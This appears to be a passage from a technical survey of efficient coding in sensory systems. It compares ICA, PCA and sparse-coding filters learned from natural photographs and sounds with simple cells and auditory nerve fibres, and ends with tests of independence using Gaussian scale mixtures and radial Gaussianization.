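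The theorem does not show that photographs are such mixtures. Bell and Sejnowski stated that an ICA solution may not exist, and that an algorithm may miss one that does. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, report that the basis functions learned from images differ when learning begins from different starting values. They suggest that images have more potential components than one run can return, perhaps infinitely many. If the model were exactly true, the best solution would be unique given enough data, so this variation is some evidence against it. The variation doesn't refute the model, though, because an algorithm can also stop at an inferior solution.

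### Three ways to decorrelate a patch

Every whitening matrix W satisfies W^T W = C^(−1), where C is the covariance matrix of the patches. Any rotation of one solution gives another, and Bell and Sejnowski compared three of these solutions.

PCA uses W = D^(−1/2) E^T, so its filters are rescaled principal directions. In photographs, the covariance of two pixels depends mainly on the displacement between them. Multiplying an image by the covariance matrix C therefore replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its surroundings, using the same weights everywhere. This changes the strength of a grating but not its frequency or orientation. The principal directions are therefore gratings that fill the patch, apart from effects at the borders.

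Symmetric whitening uses W = E D^(−1/2) E^T, the formula from the first section. Each filter is a weighted sum of all the gratings, with their peaks aligned at one pixel. With equal weights, the gratings would cancel everywhere except at that pixel. The factor D^(−1/2) gives more weight to the fine gratings, whose variance is low, and this adds a surround of opposite sign. For two pixels with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, PCA gives the filters (0.53, 0.53) and (1.58, −1.58), a sum and a difference. Symmetric whitening gives (1.49, −0.75) and (−0.75, 1.49), so each filter subtracts part of one pixel's value from the other's.

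Both matrices depend only on C. ICA chooses the rotation using the remaining statistics, which include how gratings align at edges. A filter that combines gratings of many frequencies but similar orientation, lined up at one place, responds strongly to an edge there and weakly to smooth surfaces, so the distribution of its output has a sharp peak and long tails. A grating filter sums contributions from the whole patch, so its output is closer to Gaussian. A single-pixel filter is local enough but does not sum the contrast along an edge.

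### Four scenes and 144 filters

Bell and Sejnowski took 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects. They whitened the patches symmetrically, started the weight matrix W at the identity, and passed through the data 30 times, updating the weights after every 50 patches. Random starting weights and unwhitened patches gave qualitatively similar filters, though learning was much slower.

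A conference version of the work, Bell and Sejnowski's *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, roughly sorts the 144 filters into one that responded to average brightness, 37 small checkerboards and 106 oriented filters, of which 37 were vertical, 34 horizontal and 35 diagonal. The table lists the mean excess kurtosis of the outputs for all three methods.

| Method | What selects the rotation | Typical filter | Mean excess kurtosis |
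|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | filters are orthogonal | grating across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Symmetric whitening | W is symmetric | one pixel with an opposite surround | 4.5 |
| ICA | outputs are as independent as possible | small oriented edge detector | 10.04 |

The ICA outputs have by far the heaviest tails. Nobody chose the filters in the other two rows for sparseness, but their outputs also have an excess kurtosis above 3, the value for a Laplace distribution. A heavy-tailed response to natural images is therefore not good evidence that a filter matches a cause.

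Uneven contrast alone can produce excess kurtosis this large, even in patches that contain no edges. Suppose each patch is Gaussian noise multiplied by a contrast σ that varies from patch to patch, with the average of σ² set to 1. Every filter output then has an excess kurtosis of 3 times the variance of σ², by a formula that Hyvärinen and colleagues derive for components with changing variance. If a fifth of the patches have 2.7 times the contrast of the rest, the excess kurtosis is about 3.7, almost exactly the PCA value.

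But every filter in this model has the same kurtosis whatever its shape, so the model cannot explain the rise from 3.74 to 10.04. Letting contrast vary within a patch would help explain it, because a small filter averages over less of the variation. But the filters from symmetric whitening are the smallest of the three kinds and reach a kurtosis of only 4.5, which suggests that orientation matters too. Bell and Sejnowski also plotted the joint distribution of pairs of outputs, averaged over all pairs. It looked more like the product of the separate distributions for ICA than for the other methods, though the plot doesn't measure how much dependence is left.

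### Infomax as a special case of sparse coding

The results resemble Olshausen and Field's because sparse coding reduces to ICA when the number of basis functions equals the number of pixels and there is no noise. Each patch then has exactly one set of coefficients, s = Wx, so the inner loop of sparse coding is unnecessary. Maximum-likelihood learning maximizes log|det W| minus the penalties on the coefficients, which is the infomax objective when the penalty is −log y(1 − y). The determinant term keeps the basis functions from growing, which Olshausen and Field prevented by adjusting the functions' lengths.

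The two methods differ once there is noise or an overcomplete set of features. Sparse coding allows some reconstruction error, so it can leave out directions in which the patches hardly vary. Infomax must reproduce every patch exactly, so it needs filters for those directions too. As a result, many of its filters respond to the finest detail the pixel grid can carry.

It is debatable whether that detail is signal. Bell and Sejnowski argued that there is no statistical basis for calling it noise, since sharp edges also contain weak high-frequency components, and that even sampling artefacts have local structure worth encoding. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, instead excluded about 30% of their filters, which were unoriented and only a few pixels across, as artefacts of the pixel grid. When they used PCA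 to reduce the patches from 324 dimensions to 240 before running ICA, they obtained only oriented filters.

Preprocessing also explains part of the difference between the published pictures. The infomax basis functions that Bell and Sejnowski learned from their own photographs are oriented but spread across the patch, although the corresponding filters are small. Their algorithm first learns an orthogonal matrix on whitened patches, where filters and basis functions have the same shapes. Converting back to the original pixels sharpens the filters and blurs the basis functions. When they ran the algorithm on Olshausen's images, which he had already whitened and filtered to remove the highest frequencies, they obtained localized Gabor-like basis functions at several scales, much like his.

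### Comparison with cells in monkey visual cortex

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf used 4,212 calibrated images of woods, open landscapes and towns, a much larger sample than the earlier four photographs. They took the logarithm of the light intensity, which resembles the first steps of biological vision. They then ran ICA on 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels in each run, drawn from 100 to 120 consecutive photographs. Their algorithm could find components with unusually high or unusually low kurtosis, but it found only high ones. This is better evidence for heavy tails than the infomax result, because the logistic curve used in infomax assumes them.

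They compared the filters, rather than the basis functions, with published measurements of simple cells in macaque monkeys, because a receptive field describes how a cell analyses an image, which is the filter's role.

| Property | Agreement between ICA filters and cells | Adjustment before the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial-frequency bandwidth | no significant difference (p > 0.26) | none |
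| Orientation bandwidth | no significant difference (p > 0.18) | none |
| Length | no significant difference (p > 0.68) | filter lengths rescaled to fit |
| Ratio of length to width | no significant difference (p > 0.47) | cell widths estimated from the central lobe |
| Preferred spatial frequency | clear mismatch (p < 0.001) | filter frequencies positioned freely |

The agreement on the first four properties is impressive for a model in which only the overall scale was fitted to cell shapes, but the test was lenient. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the spread between sets of photographs as the uncertainty of the ICA results, on the grounds that scenes really do differ. This made the error bars wide, so the test was unlikely to reject a match.

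The filters differed greatly between scenes. Photographs of a waterside with grass and reeds gave noticeably different filters from photographs taken inside a wood, although the two sets did not look very different at first glance. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf concluded that a large collection of images probably has more independent components than a single patch has dimensions. That would favour an overcomplete set in which different functions suit different scenes.

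The mismatch in preferred frequency is harder to dismiss. Simple cells cover a broad range of scales, whereas nearly all the ICA filters are close to the finest scale that the pixels allow. Bell and Sejnowski also found this and explained it geometrically. Smaller filters cover less of the patch, so more of them are needed to tile it. Halving a filter's length and width quadruples the number needed. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought the mismatch probably arose because still images leave out time. In a preliminary analysis of video, they found many filters tuned to low spatial frequencies, and these were tuned to faster motion.

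### Baddeley's objection and the size of the filters

Baddeley had argued in 1996 that high kurtosis is a poor guide to interesting structure, because variations in local contrast produce it anyway. He also predicted that filters chosen to maximize kurtosis would be implausibly small, only about two pixels wide. Bell and Sejnowski conceded that their results partly supported this prediction, since the filters with the highest kurtosis were mostly very thin edge detectors. But they questioned whether such filters were physiologically unrealistic, because the eye moves and the cortex samples images quite differently from a program that cuts out random patches.

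Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado (2006), in *Contributions to ICA of Natural Images*, showed why ICA filters have a fine scale. In the original pixel space, each filter is a sum of principal directions, each weighted by a rotation coefficient divided by the square root of that direction's variance. If power falls as 1/f², a grating with six cycles across the patch has 1/36 of the variance of a grating with one cycle, so its weight is six times as large for the same coefficient. The filters therefore emphasize high frequencies unless the rotation gives them small coefficients. The paper is about maximizing kurtosis, but this weighting applies to any method that whitens the patches and then rotates them.

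Their experiments also revealed a problem specific to kurtosis. When they cut a single photograph into 1,764 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, nearly all the basis functions they obtained resembled individual patches containing edges. Most components had one enormous value, on the patch that the basis function resembled. This can happen even with pure noise. A white patch of 144 dimensions has a length of about 12, so a filter aligned with it has an output of 12 standard deviations on that patch. This value adds roughly 12^4 divided by the number of patches to the kurtosis, which is about 12 for 1,764 patches and 1.2 for 17,595. High-contrast patches add much more, because the contribution grows with the fourth power of a patch's length. Infomax is less vulnerable because its penalty grows only in proportion to a large output.

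The pixel grid also affects the orientations of the filters. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf found an excess of horizontal and vertical filters, so they rotated every patch by a random angle to remove any preferred direction from the scenes. The excess shrank but did not disappear, which means part of it must have come from the square grid.

They tested the effect of resolution by keeping only 160, 80 or 40 principal components before running ICA. The filters became coarser with fewer components, but the relative distributions of their other properties stayed much the same. Their elongated, band-limited shape therefore persists across preprocessing choices, while their absolute size mostly reflects how much fine detail the experimenter left in the patches.

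## Efficient codes for natural sounds

ICA finds oriented, band-limited filters in photographs of woods, towns and open country. For sound, however, it finds different kinds of filters in recordings of snapping twigs than in recordings of animal calls, so the "natural" features of sound depend on which recordings are in the training set.

A sound patch is a run of consecutive samples of air pressure. Researchers usually compare the filters learned from these patches with fibres of the auditory nerve, which carry signals from the cochlea in the inner ear towards the brain. Each fibre responds to a limited range of frequencies.

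### Bandwidth, sharpness and timing

A filter's bandwidth is the width of the range of frequencies that it lets through. Its sharpness is

Q = centre frequency / bandwidth

so a filter centred on 1,000 Hz with a bandwidth of 200 Hz has a Q of 5. Physiologists often report Q10, for which the bandwidth runs between the two points where the response has dropped by 10 decibels, to a tenth of its peak power.

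No filter can be both very narrow in frequency and very brief. If σ_t and σ_f are the standard deviations of its energy over time and over frequency, then

σ_t σ_f ≥ 1/(4π)

A filter with a σ_t of 1 millisecond therefore has a σ_f of at least 80 Hz, and one with a σ_t of 0.1 milliseconds has a σ_f of at least 800 Hz. Long filters can separate neighbouring tones but blur the timing of a click, and short filters do the reverse.

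A complete code for a short window can trade time resolution against frequency resolution in several ways. For example, 128 samples at 16,000 samples per second last 8 milliseconds. A Fourier code describes them with sinusoids that fill the window, at multiples of 125 Hz. These all have about the same bandwidth, so Q, the ratio of center frequency to bandwidth, doubles with every octave. A wavelet code keeps the number of cycles constant, so its filters get shorter as their frequency rises, their bandwidth grows in proportion, and Q stays the same. Both codes need about 64 functions to cover the octave from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz. The Fourier code uses 32 frequencies with two phases each, while the wavelet code uses broad bands repeated at many moments.

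The cochlea falls between a Fourier code and a wavelet code. In *Two stages of bandwidth scaling drives efficient neural coding of natural sounds*, He, Stevenson and Escabí (2023) use a standard model of the cochlea in which a filter centred on f Hz has a bandwidth of 24.7 × (0.00437f + 1) Hz. The table compares the sharpness of these filters with that of a Fourier code and a wavelet code whose bandwidth is a fifth of the centre frequency.

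| Centre frequency | Q in the Fourier code | Q in the cochlear model | Q in the wavelet code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | 2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1,000 Hz | 8 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 4,000 Hz | 32 | 8.8 | 5 |

### Three classes of sound

Lewicki (2002), in *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, applied ICA to 128-sample windows from three types of recordings: non-biological environmental sounds, animal vocalizations, and American English speech. The environmental sounds gave wavelet-like filters. The vocalizations gave Fourier-like filters, close to sinusoids that fill the window, and speech gave filters in between.

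The difference makes sense if ICA selects filters with rare, large responses. A snapping twig produces a brief burst of energy at many frequencies. A brief filter at the right moment captures much of that energy in one response, whereas sinusoids that fill the window would spread it across many coefficients. An animal call is often nearly periodic and lasts longer than 8 milliseconds. A few long sinusoids describe it well, but brief filters would have to respond repeatedly throughout the window.

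Lewicki compared the sharpness (Q10) of the learned filters with that of auditory nerve fibers in two published sets of recordings from cats. In those recordings, Q10 rises with frequency, but less steeply than in a Fourier code. Filters learned from speech matched the cat data, as did filters learned from a mixture of two parts environmental sounds to one part vocalizations. Filters learned from environmental sounds alone or vocalizations alone did not.

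Control experiments help show where the filters come from. One replaced ICA with PCA. For every class of sound, as for photographs, the principal directions are close to sinusoids, so PCA can't produce the wavelet-like filters. Another control used sparse noise with no temporal structure. If every sample is an independent draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, the samples themselves are the independent components, and by Comon's theorem ICA should return filters that each pick out one sample. Sparseness alone is therefore not enough to produce frequency tuning.

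The last control used speech from a single talker. The filters fitted the harmonics of that person's voice (the multiples of its pitch) instead of the general properties of speech. A narrow sample of recordings therefore changes the learned filters even within one class of sound.

The match between the mixture and the cat's ear is weaker evidence than it first appears. Environmental sounds give a relation between sharpness and frequency that is too flat, and vocalizations give one that is too steep, so some mixture of the two was likely to come close. Nobody has independently measured how much of each a cat's ancestors heard. The match with speech is more impressive because there is no such ratio to adjust, though it is odd that human speech should suit a cat's ear. Lewicki and Evan Smith later suggested that speech has adapted to the coding capacity of the mammalian auditory system. Speech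 is also itself a mixture of nearly periodic vowels and many brief consonants, which may help explain the match.

Another explanation of the nerve fibres' bandwidths doesn't involve sparseness. Power in natural sounds tends to fall as frequency rises. If power per hertz falls as 1/f, a filter whose bandwidth is proportional to f passes the same power at every centre frequency, but a filter with a fixed bandwidth passes only a sixteenth as much at 4,000 Hz as at 250 Hz. He and colleagues analysed 457 recordings, totalling 4.8 hours, and found that the widening bandwidths of their cochlear model whiten its output, evening out the power across frequency bands. A second stage, modelled on the auditory midbrain, did the same for the rises and falls in loudness within each band.

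This argument depends only on the power spectrum, so it cannot explain why wavelets suit one class of sound and sinusoids another. A Fourier code with a separate gain for each frequency would whiten the output just as well. But the argument implies that cochlea-like bandwidths alone are not evidence that a system has found sparse causes.

### Fifteen languages

Lewicki used only about four minutes of speech, all in one language. Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system*, repeated the analysis on fifteen languages, including Greek, Mandarin, Tahitian and Xhosa. (Their earlier poster, *Does the Auditory System Efficiently Code All Languages Or Just American English?* (2015), covered fourteen.) They collected about ten minutes of clean recordings per language, or seven for Tahitian, cut them into 8-millisecond windows, and ran ICA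 with a Laplace prior ten times for each language. The results hardly varied between runs, but every run started from the same matrix, so their agreement doesn't rule out other solutions.

For each language they plotted Q10 against centre frequency, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. The slopes were close to those for the cat in nearly every language, but the Swedish slope was noticeably steeper. They compared the slopes by eye, without a statistical test.

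The height of the lines matched less well. In several languages the learned filters were sharper than the cat's nerve fibres, especially where the recordings came from several talkers, as with Mandarin (87 talkers) and Xhosa (11). Stilp and Assgari pointed to studies suggesting that human hearing is more sharply tuned than a cat's, which would help explain the gap, but the studies are disputed.

Five of the fifteen languages had only one talker, including Swedish, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The relation between sharpness and frequency was looser in Tagalog, Vietnamese and Urhobo, which had five talkers. This is unsurprising given Lewicki's single-talker result. The fifteen languages support the claim that sharpness rises with frequency in much the same way across human speech. They are less informative about how sharp the best filters are, because the filters for the languages with the most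 talkers match the cat data less closely.

### Kernels placed at exact times

Lewicki and Sejnowski (1998), in *Coding time-varying signals using sparse, shift-invariant representations*, pointed out that the boundaries of fixed windows fall arbitrarily in relation to the sound. The same click can land at the start of a window, in the middle, or across the boundary between two. In a windowed code, these are different patterns, and each position needs its own basis function. This duplication also distorts the population of filters, because brief high-frequency functions need many copies to cover the window.

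In 2004 Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, did away with the windows. They described a whole sound x(t) as a sum of short waveforms, called kernels, each of which can start at any moment:

x(t) = sum over m and i of s_i^m φ_m(t − τ_i^m) + noise

Here φ_m is the m-th kernel, and its i-th occurrence starts at time τ_i^m with strength s_i^m. One kernel can now describe every click of a given shape, whenever it occurs. The code is also highly overcomplete. With 30 kernels and 16,000 samples per second, each second of sound has 480,000 possible events, 30 times the number of samples.

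Finding the smallest set of events that reproduces a sound is hard, so Smith and Lewicki used an approximate method called matching pursuit. The algorithm slides each kernel along the sound and takes the dot product at every position. It picks the kernel and position with the largest dot product and records them as an event, with the dot product as its strength. It then subtracts the kernel, multiplied by that strength, from the sound. The search repeats on what is left until the largest dot product falls below a threshold. Because every kernel has unit norm, subtracting an event of strength s lowers the remaining energy by s², so each step removes as much energy as any single event could.

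Matching pursuit returns a sparse description of a sound, but not necessarily the sparsest, because the best single step is not always part of the best overall description. Suppose the kernels are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the signal is (1, 1, 0). The sum of the first two kernels is exactly the signal. But the third has a dot product of 1.2 with the signal, against 1 for each of the others, so matching pursuit takes the third kernel first and then needs several more events to correct the error.

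To learn the kernels, the algorithm first encodes a sound and then moves each kernel in the direction of

the sum over i of s_i^m × (the remaining error around time τ_i^m)

This is the learning rule of sparse coding, except that the algorithm updates each kernel using only the moments at which it was active. After each step, the algorithm rescales every kernel to unit norm. It also pads the ends of each kernel with zeros, lengthens the kernel if learning puts enough energy into the padding, and trims ends that carry almost no energy. The algorithm therefore learns the duration of each kernel too, whereas in Lewicki's earlier work the window set an upper limit.

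### Kernel shapes and cochlear filters

Smith and Lewicki started with 30 kernels of random noise, each 100 samples long, and trained them on TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences. The initial threshold left an error with about 6% of the sound's power. They raised the threshold as the kernels improved, so that the error still contained structure to learn from. They noted that high frequencies carry little power in natural sounds, so some high-frequency structure may never pass the threshold, in which case no kernel can learn it.

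The learned kernels were sinusoids with a sharp attack and a gradual decay, and each covered a limited band of frequencies. Filters measured in the auditory nerve have the same lopsided shape. To measure one, physiologists play white noise to an animal and average the stretches of noise that came before each impulse in a nerve fibre. Smith and Lewicki paired each kernel with a filter measured this way in a cat. The correlation was above 0.8 for 25 of the 30 kernels and above 0.5 for the other five.

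These correlations somewhat overstate how well the kernels match the recorded filters. For each kernel, Smith and Lewicki chose the recorded filter closest in centre frequency and envelope, then aligned the two by hand. With a large set of recordings to choose from, they could probably have found a fairly good match for any smooth band-limited kernel. The comparison of whole populations is stronger evidence because it involved no pairing. Across the 30 kernels, bandwidth rose with centre frequency along much the same line as in the cat, and the centre frequencies had roughly the logarithmic spacing found in the cochlea.

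Natural sounds tend to start abruptly and die away slowly. No method based on correlations alone could learn this asymmetry, because a recording played backwards has the same power spectrum as the original. The whitening argument therefore cannot explain the sharp attack, though it can explain why bandwidths grow with frequency.

### Coding efficiency

Smith and Lewicki also estimated the bit rate of their code. They rounded the strengths of the events and the times between successive uses of a kernel to varying degrees of precision, estimated the entropy of the rounded values, and multiplied it by the number of values per second. They then rebuilt the sound and measured its signal-to-noise ratio. They repeated this procedure with the coefficients of a Fourier code and a standard wavelet code.

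| Bit rate for speech | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 kilobits per second | learned kernels reach about twice the fidelity of Fourier or wavelet codes |
| below 40 kilobits per second | kernel codes do better |
| above 60 kilobits per second | Fourier and wavelet codes do much better |

The same speech takes 256 kilobits per second uncompressed, at 16 bits per sample. Gammatone kernels, which have a fixed mathematical shape that approximates cochlear filters, did nearly as well as the learned ones. Learning gave a small but significant gain, which was larger for music.

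The reversal at high bit rates means that the sparse code is more efficient only for approximate reconstructions, which suggests a limit to how sparse speech is. A few events capture the loud structure of speech using few bits. The remaining sound is quieter and fits the kernels less well, so each further event removes little energy but still needs bits to encode its time and strength. Smith and Lewicki suggested that the kernels, trained with a higher threshold, were poorly adapted to very quiet sounds.

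### Natural sounds and the choice of mixture

Smith and Lewicki returned to the question of which sounds to train on in their 2006 *Nature* paper, *Efficient auditory coding*. They used three classes of sound, which Zhang (2018), in lecture slides with the same title, describes as mammal vocalizations, brief environmental sounds such as cracking twigs, and continuous ones such as rain. Training on a combination of the three gave kernels that matched the cat's filters, and different random starting points gave similar results. Training on speech alone also gave this match, but training on environmental sounds alone or vocalizations alone did not.

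*Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (Carlson, Ming and DeWeese, 2012) reports that the earlier researchers had to adjust the proportions in the combination until the results resembled those from speech. They also had to select stretches of the field recordings with little background noise, and calls from one animal at a time instead of a chorus. So the recordings that produced the best match were cleaner than what an animal would usually hear.

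*Efficiency measures* (DeWeese and Zador, 2006), a commentary on the 2006 paper, uses an analogy to explain why an efficient code depends on the set of sounds. Suppose you may use only four words to describe the sound of an instrument. For a rock band you might choose "guitar", "bass", "drums" and "keyboard", and for an orchestra "woodwind", "brass", "percussion" and "string". Each vocabulary is efficient for its own group but inefficient for the other.

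Audio engineers reached a similar conclusion. MP3 encoders switch between a long window for steady sounds and a short one for sudden sounds, because no single window length is best for both.

### Sparse codes of spectrograms

Later stages of hearing work with patterns that last much longer than 8 milliseconds. To study these, researchers often replace the waveform with a spectrogram, which gives the power in each frequency band at each moment. A patch of spectrogram is like a small image, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. It omits the phase of the sound, so features learned from spectrograms are not comparable with those learned from waveforms.

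In *Learning of sparse auditory receptive fields*, Körding, König and Klein (2002) trained 100 units on 250-millisecond patches of spectrogram. Because power is never negative, they maximized the skewness of the responses instead of their kurtosis, which favours units that are usually quiet and occasionally respond strongly in one direction. By their visual count, 98 units responded to a limited stretch of time, all 100 responded to a limited range of frequencies, and 37 were selective for the pitch of the voice. Such pitch selectivity is uncommon in recordings from real neurons.

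The features depended on both the speaker and the resolution of the input. All the speech came from one person, Körding, reading in German and English. The units favoured the frequencies where that voice had the most energy, whereas animal recordings show a more even spread. When the researchers reduced the spectrograms from 64 frequency bands to 16, the striped patterns associated with pitch disappeared.

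Klein, König and Körding (2003), in *Sparse spectrotemporal coding of sounds*, used a similar method on a collection of speech. Their units were also confined to small regions of time and frequency, and several regions could excite or inhibit the same unit, which made it selective for particular changes in the sound. The method had fewer units than input dimensions, and Carlson and colleagues suspected that this had limited the variety of features.

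Carlson and colleagues therefore varied the number of units. They used speech in about 30 languages, cut into 216-millisecond patches of 256 frequencies by 25 time points. PCA reduced these 6,400 values to 200 dimensions, which kept over 93% of the variance. They then trained sets of basis functions ranging in size from half to four times the number of dimensions.

The smallest set already contained stacks of harmonics, sudden onsets across many frequencies, and patterns resembling formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. Other functions looked like small checkerboards of raised and lowered power. These checkerboards were used the most and the harmonic stacks the least. Larger sets added more complicated patterns. Some of the checkerboards resembled the receptive fields of neurons in the inferior colliculus, a part of the auditory midbrain, and none of the earlier models had predicted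 these.

Replacing the spectrogram with a more realistic model of the cochlea made the features smoother and simpler, and a half-complete set trained on that input lacked the midbrain-like patterns. The less realistic input gave the better match to the brain, which is a reason for caution. Another is that Carlson and colleagues matched the receptive fields by eye, using selected examples. They did not fit the model to the neurons, but they compared several versions and emphasized the one that agreed best.

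The shapes were similar whether the penalty was on the number of active units or on their total activity. Carlson and colleagues took this as a hint that speech is a sum of a few causes, since a mathematical result shows that penalizing total activity can recover such causes when they exist. But the similarity does not establish that speech has sparse causes, because the two penalties can also agree on data that have none.

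Most of these features look nothing like the Gabor functions learned from photographs, so what is learned depends heavily on the statistics of the input. Sparseness may not be the only objective that would capture those statistics. *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input* (2018) proposes prediction as an alternative, and questions whether the brain can complete the repeated competition between units that sparse coding requires before the sound changes.

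### What a network trained on sound should learn

These experiments suggest what the filters in a network's first layer should look like if that layer works on raw waveforms and training favors an efficient description of them.

| Training audio | Expected filters |
|---|---|
| Speech from many talkers | sharpness rises moderately with frequency, sharp attack and slow decay |
| Speech from one talker | tuned to the harmonics of that voice |
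| Music | longer, with narrower bandwidths |
| Mostly clicks, cracks and other brief sounds | short at high frequencies, with nearly constant sharpness |
| General audio | dependent on the proportions of the other classes |

The prediction for music has the least evidence. Smith and Lewicki reported that kernels trained on music lasted longer than those trained on speech and seemed to represent harmonics better than gammatones did, but they gave few details.

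The filters learned from general audio can depend on how loud the recordings are, as well as on how many hours there are of each class. Methods that minimize squared error give more weight to loud recordings, because doubling a sound's amplitude quadruples its contribution to the error. Two collections with the same labels in the same proportions could therefore favour different filters if only one of them adjusts every clip to the same volume.

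The design of the network also limits which filters it can learn. A filter that lasts 8 milliseconds can't have a bandwidth much below 125 Hz, no matter how tonal the music is. A network that receives spectrograms can't learn the first stage of filtering, because an engineer has already chosen it. And a network trained to recognize words can discard whatever doesn't help with that task, while ICA and matching pursuit are designed to represent the whole sound. Cochlea-like filters in such a network would be consistent with efficient coding, but their absence would be only weak evidence against it.

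A large network trained on several classes of sound could have both long filters for calls and music and short filters for cracks and clicks, instead of a single compromise between them. In a recording that contains only one of these classes, the features suited to the other would mostly be inactive, which is the kind of rarity that superposition requires. But the features suited to the class that is present would tend to be active together, so their activity would be rare across the whole collection but not independent.

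## Tests of whether the components are independent

ICA makes its outputs as independent as a linear transformation can, but they may still depend on one another. Testing independence requires measuring several outputs together, because an edge-like filter shape and high kurtosis each describe only one output at a time.

### Large responses occur together

Simoncelli (1997), in *Statistical Models for Images*, decomposed photographs into wavelet coefficients, the responses of small band-pass filters at several scales and orientations. The coefficients were heavy-tailed, with an excess kurtosis between 11.5 and 20 in four example images. Large coefficients clustered along ridges that followed the orientation of the filter, and they tended to appear at the same places at neighbouring scales and orientations.

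Simoncelli could predict the magnitude of a coefficient from the magnitudes of eleven others: eight neighbours at the same scale and orientation, two coefficients at other orientations, and one at a coarser scale. The actual magnitude rose in proportion to the prediction when the prediction was large, but very small predictions carried almost no information. Neighbours also helped to remove noise. In one example, cleaning each coefficient separately raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 4.8 to 11.7 decibels, and using the neighbours as well raised it to 12.7.

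Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, summarized this dependence in a formula. If L_1 and L_2 are the responses of two filters to the same signal, then

variance of L_2, given L_1 = w L_1² + σ²

where w is the strength of the dependence and σ² is the variance that L_1 does not predict. The mean of L_2 stays at zero whatever the value of L_1, so the two responses are uncorrelated. A strong response in one filter makes a strong response in the other more likely, but gives no hint of its sign. Schwartz and Simoncelli found this pattern with a vertical filter and a diagonal filter four pixels away, and also with two sound filters tuned to 2,000 and 2,840 Hz.

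White noise passed through the same filters showed negligible dependence, so the pattern comes from the signals, not the filters. The pattern also appeared between orthogonal filters, between filters that did not overlap, and between filters optimized for independence. The last case matters most here because it means that the outputs of ICA are also dependent.

### One contrast for the whole patch

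Gaussian noise with a contrast that varies from patch to patch, the model that could account for the kurtosis of Bell and Sejnowski's PCA outputs, produces both the heavy tails and the shared variance. It is an example of a Gaussian scale mixture, in which

x = √z u

where u is a Gaussian vector and z is a random positive number, independent of u, that multiplies every component of the patch. The factor √z acts as a local contrast: high in a busy part of the picture and low in a smooth one. Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, showed that such mixtures can accurately describe both the separate and the joint distributions of wavelet coefficients. The single switch that turned two causes on and off together, in the example near the start, is the special case in which z is either zero or one fixed value.

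Now suppose that the components of u are independent with unit variance, and that z has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Take any filter w of unit length. Its response is

w·x = √z (w·u)

and w·u is a standard Gaussian whichever filter we choose. For a fixed z, the response is Gaussian with variance z, so the average of e^(itw·x) is e^(−t²z/2). Averaging this over z gives 1/(1 + t²/2). That function identifies a Laplace distribution with unit variance, so every filter has a Laplace response.

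The kurtosis also matches that of a Laplace distribution. Excess kurtosis in this model is 3 times the variance of z, which is 1 here, so it equals 3 (a kurtosis of 6 before subtracting 3).

The model has no sparse causes, and among patches with the same contrast, its data are plain Gaussian noise. But across all patches, the filter outputs have a sharp peak and long tails in every direction, so someone who examined the filters one at a time might conclude that the data contain sparse causes.

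The components also show the dependence that Schwartz and Simoncelli measured. Working out the average of z for a given x_1 yields

variance of x_2, given x_1 = 1/2 + |x_1|/√2

which is 0.5 when x_1 is zero and 2.6 when x_1 is 3. The rise is linear instead of quadratic, but the effect is much the same: the spread of one response widens with the size of the other.

### Rescaling succeeds where rotation fails

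Gaussian scale mixtures are elliptical distributions. Whitening makes an elliptical distribution spherical, so its density depends only on a vector's length. Rotating the whitened data then changes neither the density nor the multi-information, so PCA, symmetric whitening and ICA all leave the same dependence between the components. This dependence is greater than zero unless the data are Gaussian, because the Gaussian is the only spherical distribution with independent components.

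Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, therefore proposed changing the lengths of the vectors. Their method, radial Gaussianization, works as follows:

1. Whiten the data.
2. Measure the length r of each vector, and find the fraction of vectors that are shorter.
3. Find the length g(r) that exceeds the same fraction of vectors in a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions and unit variance.
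4. Multiply the vector by g(r)/r, which gives it the new length and keeps its direction.

With two components and an exponentially distributed z, a vector of length 0.5 grows to 0.79, while vectors of length 3 and 6 shrink to 2.54 and 3.78. The transform strengthens low-contrast patches and weakens high-contrast ones so that the distribution of lengths matches that of Gaussian noise. If the original distribution was elliptical, the result is exactly Gaussian and its components are independent.

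Lyu and Simoncelli also split the multi-information of whitened data into parts, which helps to explain when each method works:

multi-information = R + U − (G_1 + … + G_n)

R measures how far the distribution of lengths is from a Gaussian's. U measures how unevenly the directions are spread at each length. Each G_i measures how far component i is from Gaussian on its own. A rotation cannot change R or U, so ICA can lower the total only by finding components with larger G's. In spherical data, the G's are the same in every direction, so ICA cannot lower the total.

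Radial Gaussianization sets R to zero and leaves U unchanged, but it also changes the G's. If the components start out independent and heavy-tailed, the G's fall by more than R does, so the total rises. The method makes the components dependent because it scales both by the same factor, so a large value in one shrinks the other.

### Pairs and blocks of image responses

Lyu and Simoncelli tried the methods on ten photographs. They took the logarithm of the light intensity and applied a band-pass filter with no preferred orientation, which removed the local average brightness. They then estimated the multi-information between pairs of filtered pixels at different separations.

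| Separation | Whitening | ICA after whitening | Radial Gaussianization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent or very close | removes about 20% | adds nothing | removes nearly all |
| About 12 to 32 pixels | removes less | adds a modest reduction | nearly complete below 16 pixels, then worsens |
| Beyond 32 pixels | little dependence to remove | adds very little | can increase the dependence |

The joint histograms were consistent with these results. For close pairs, the contours were nearly circular after whitening but were not spaced like those of a Gaussian. For distant pairs, the histograms looked like the product of two heavy-tailed distributions.

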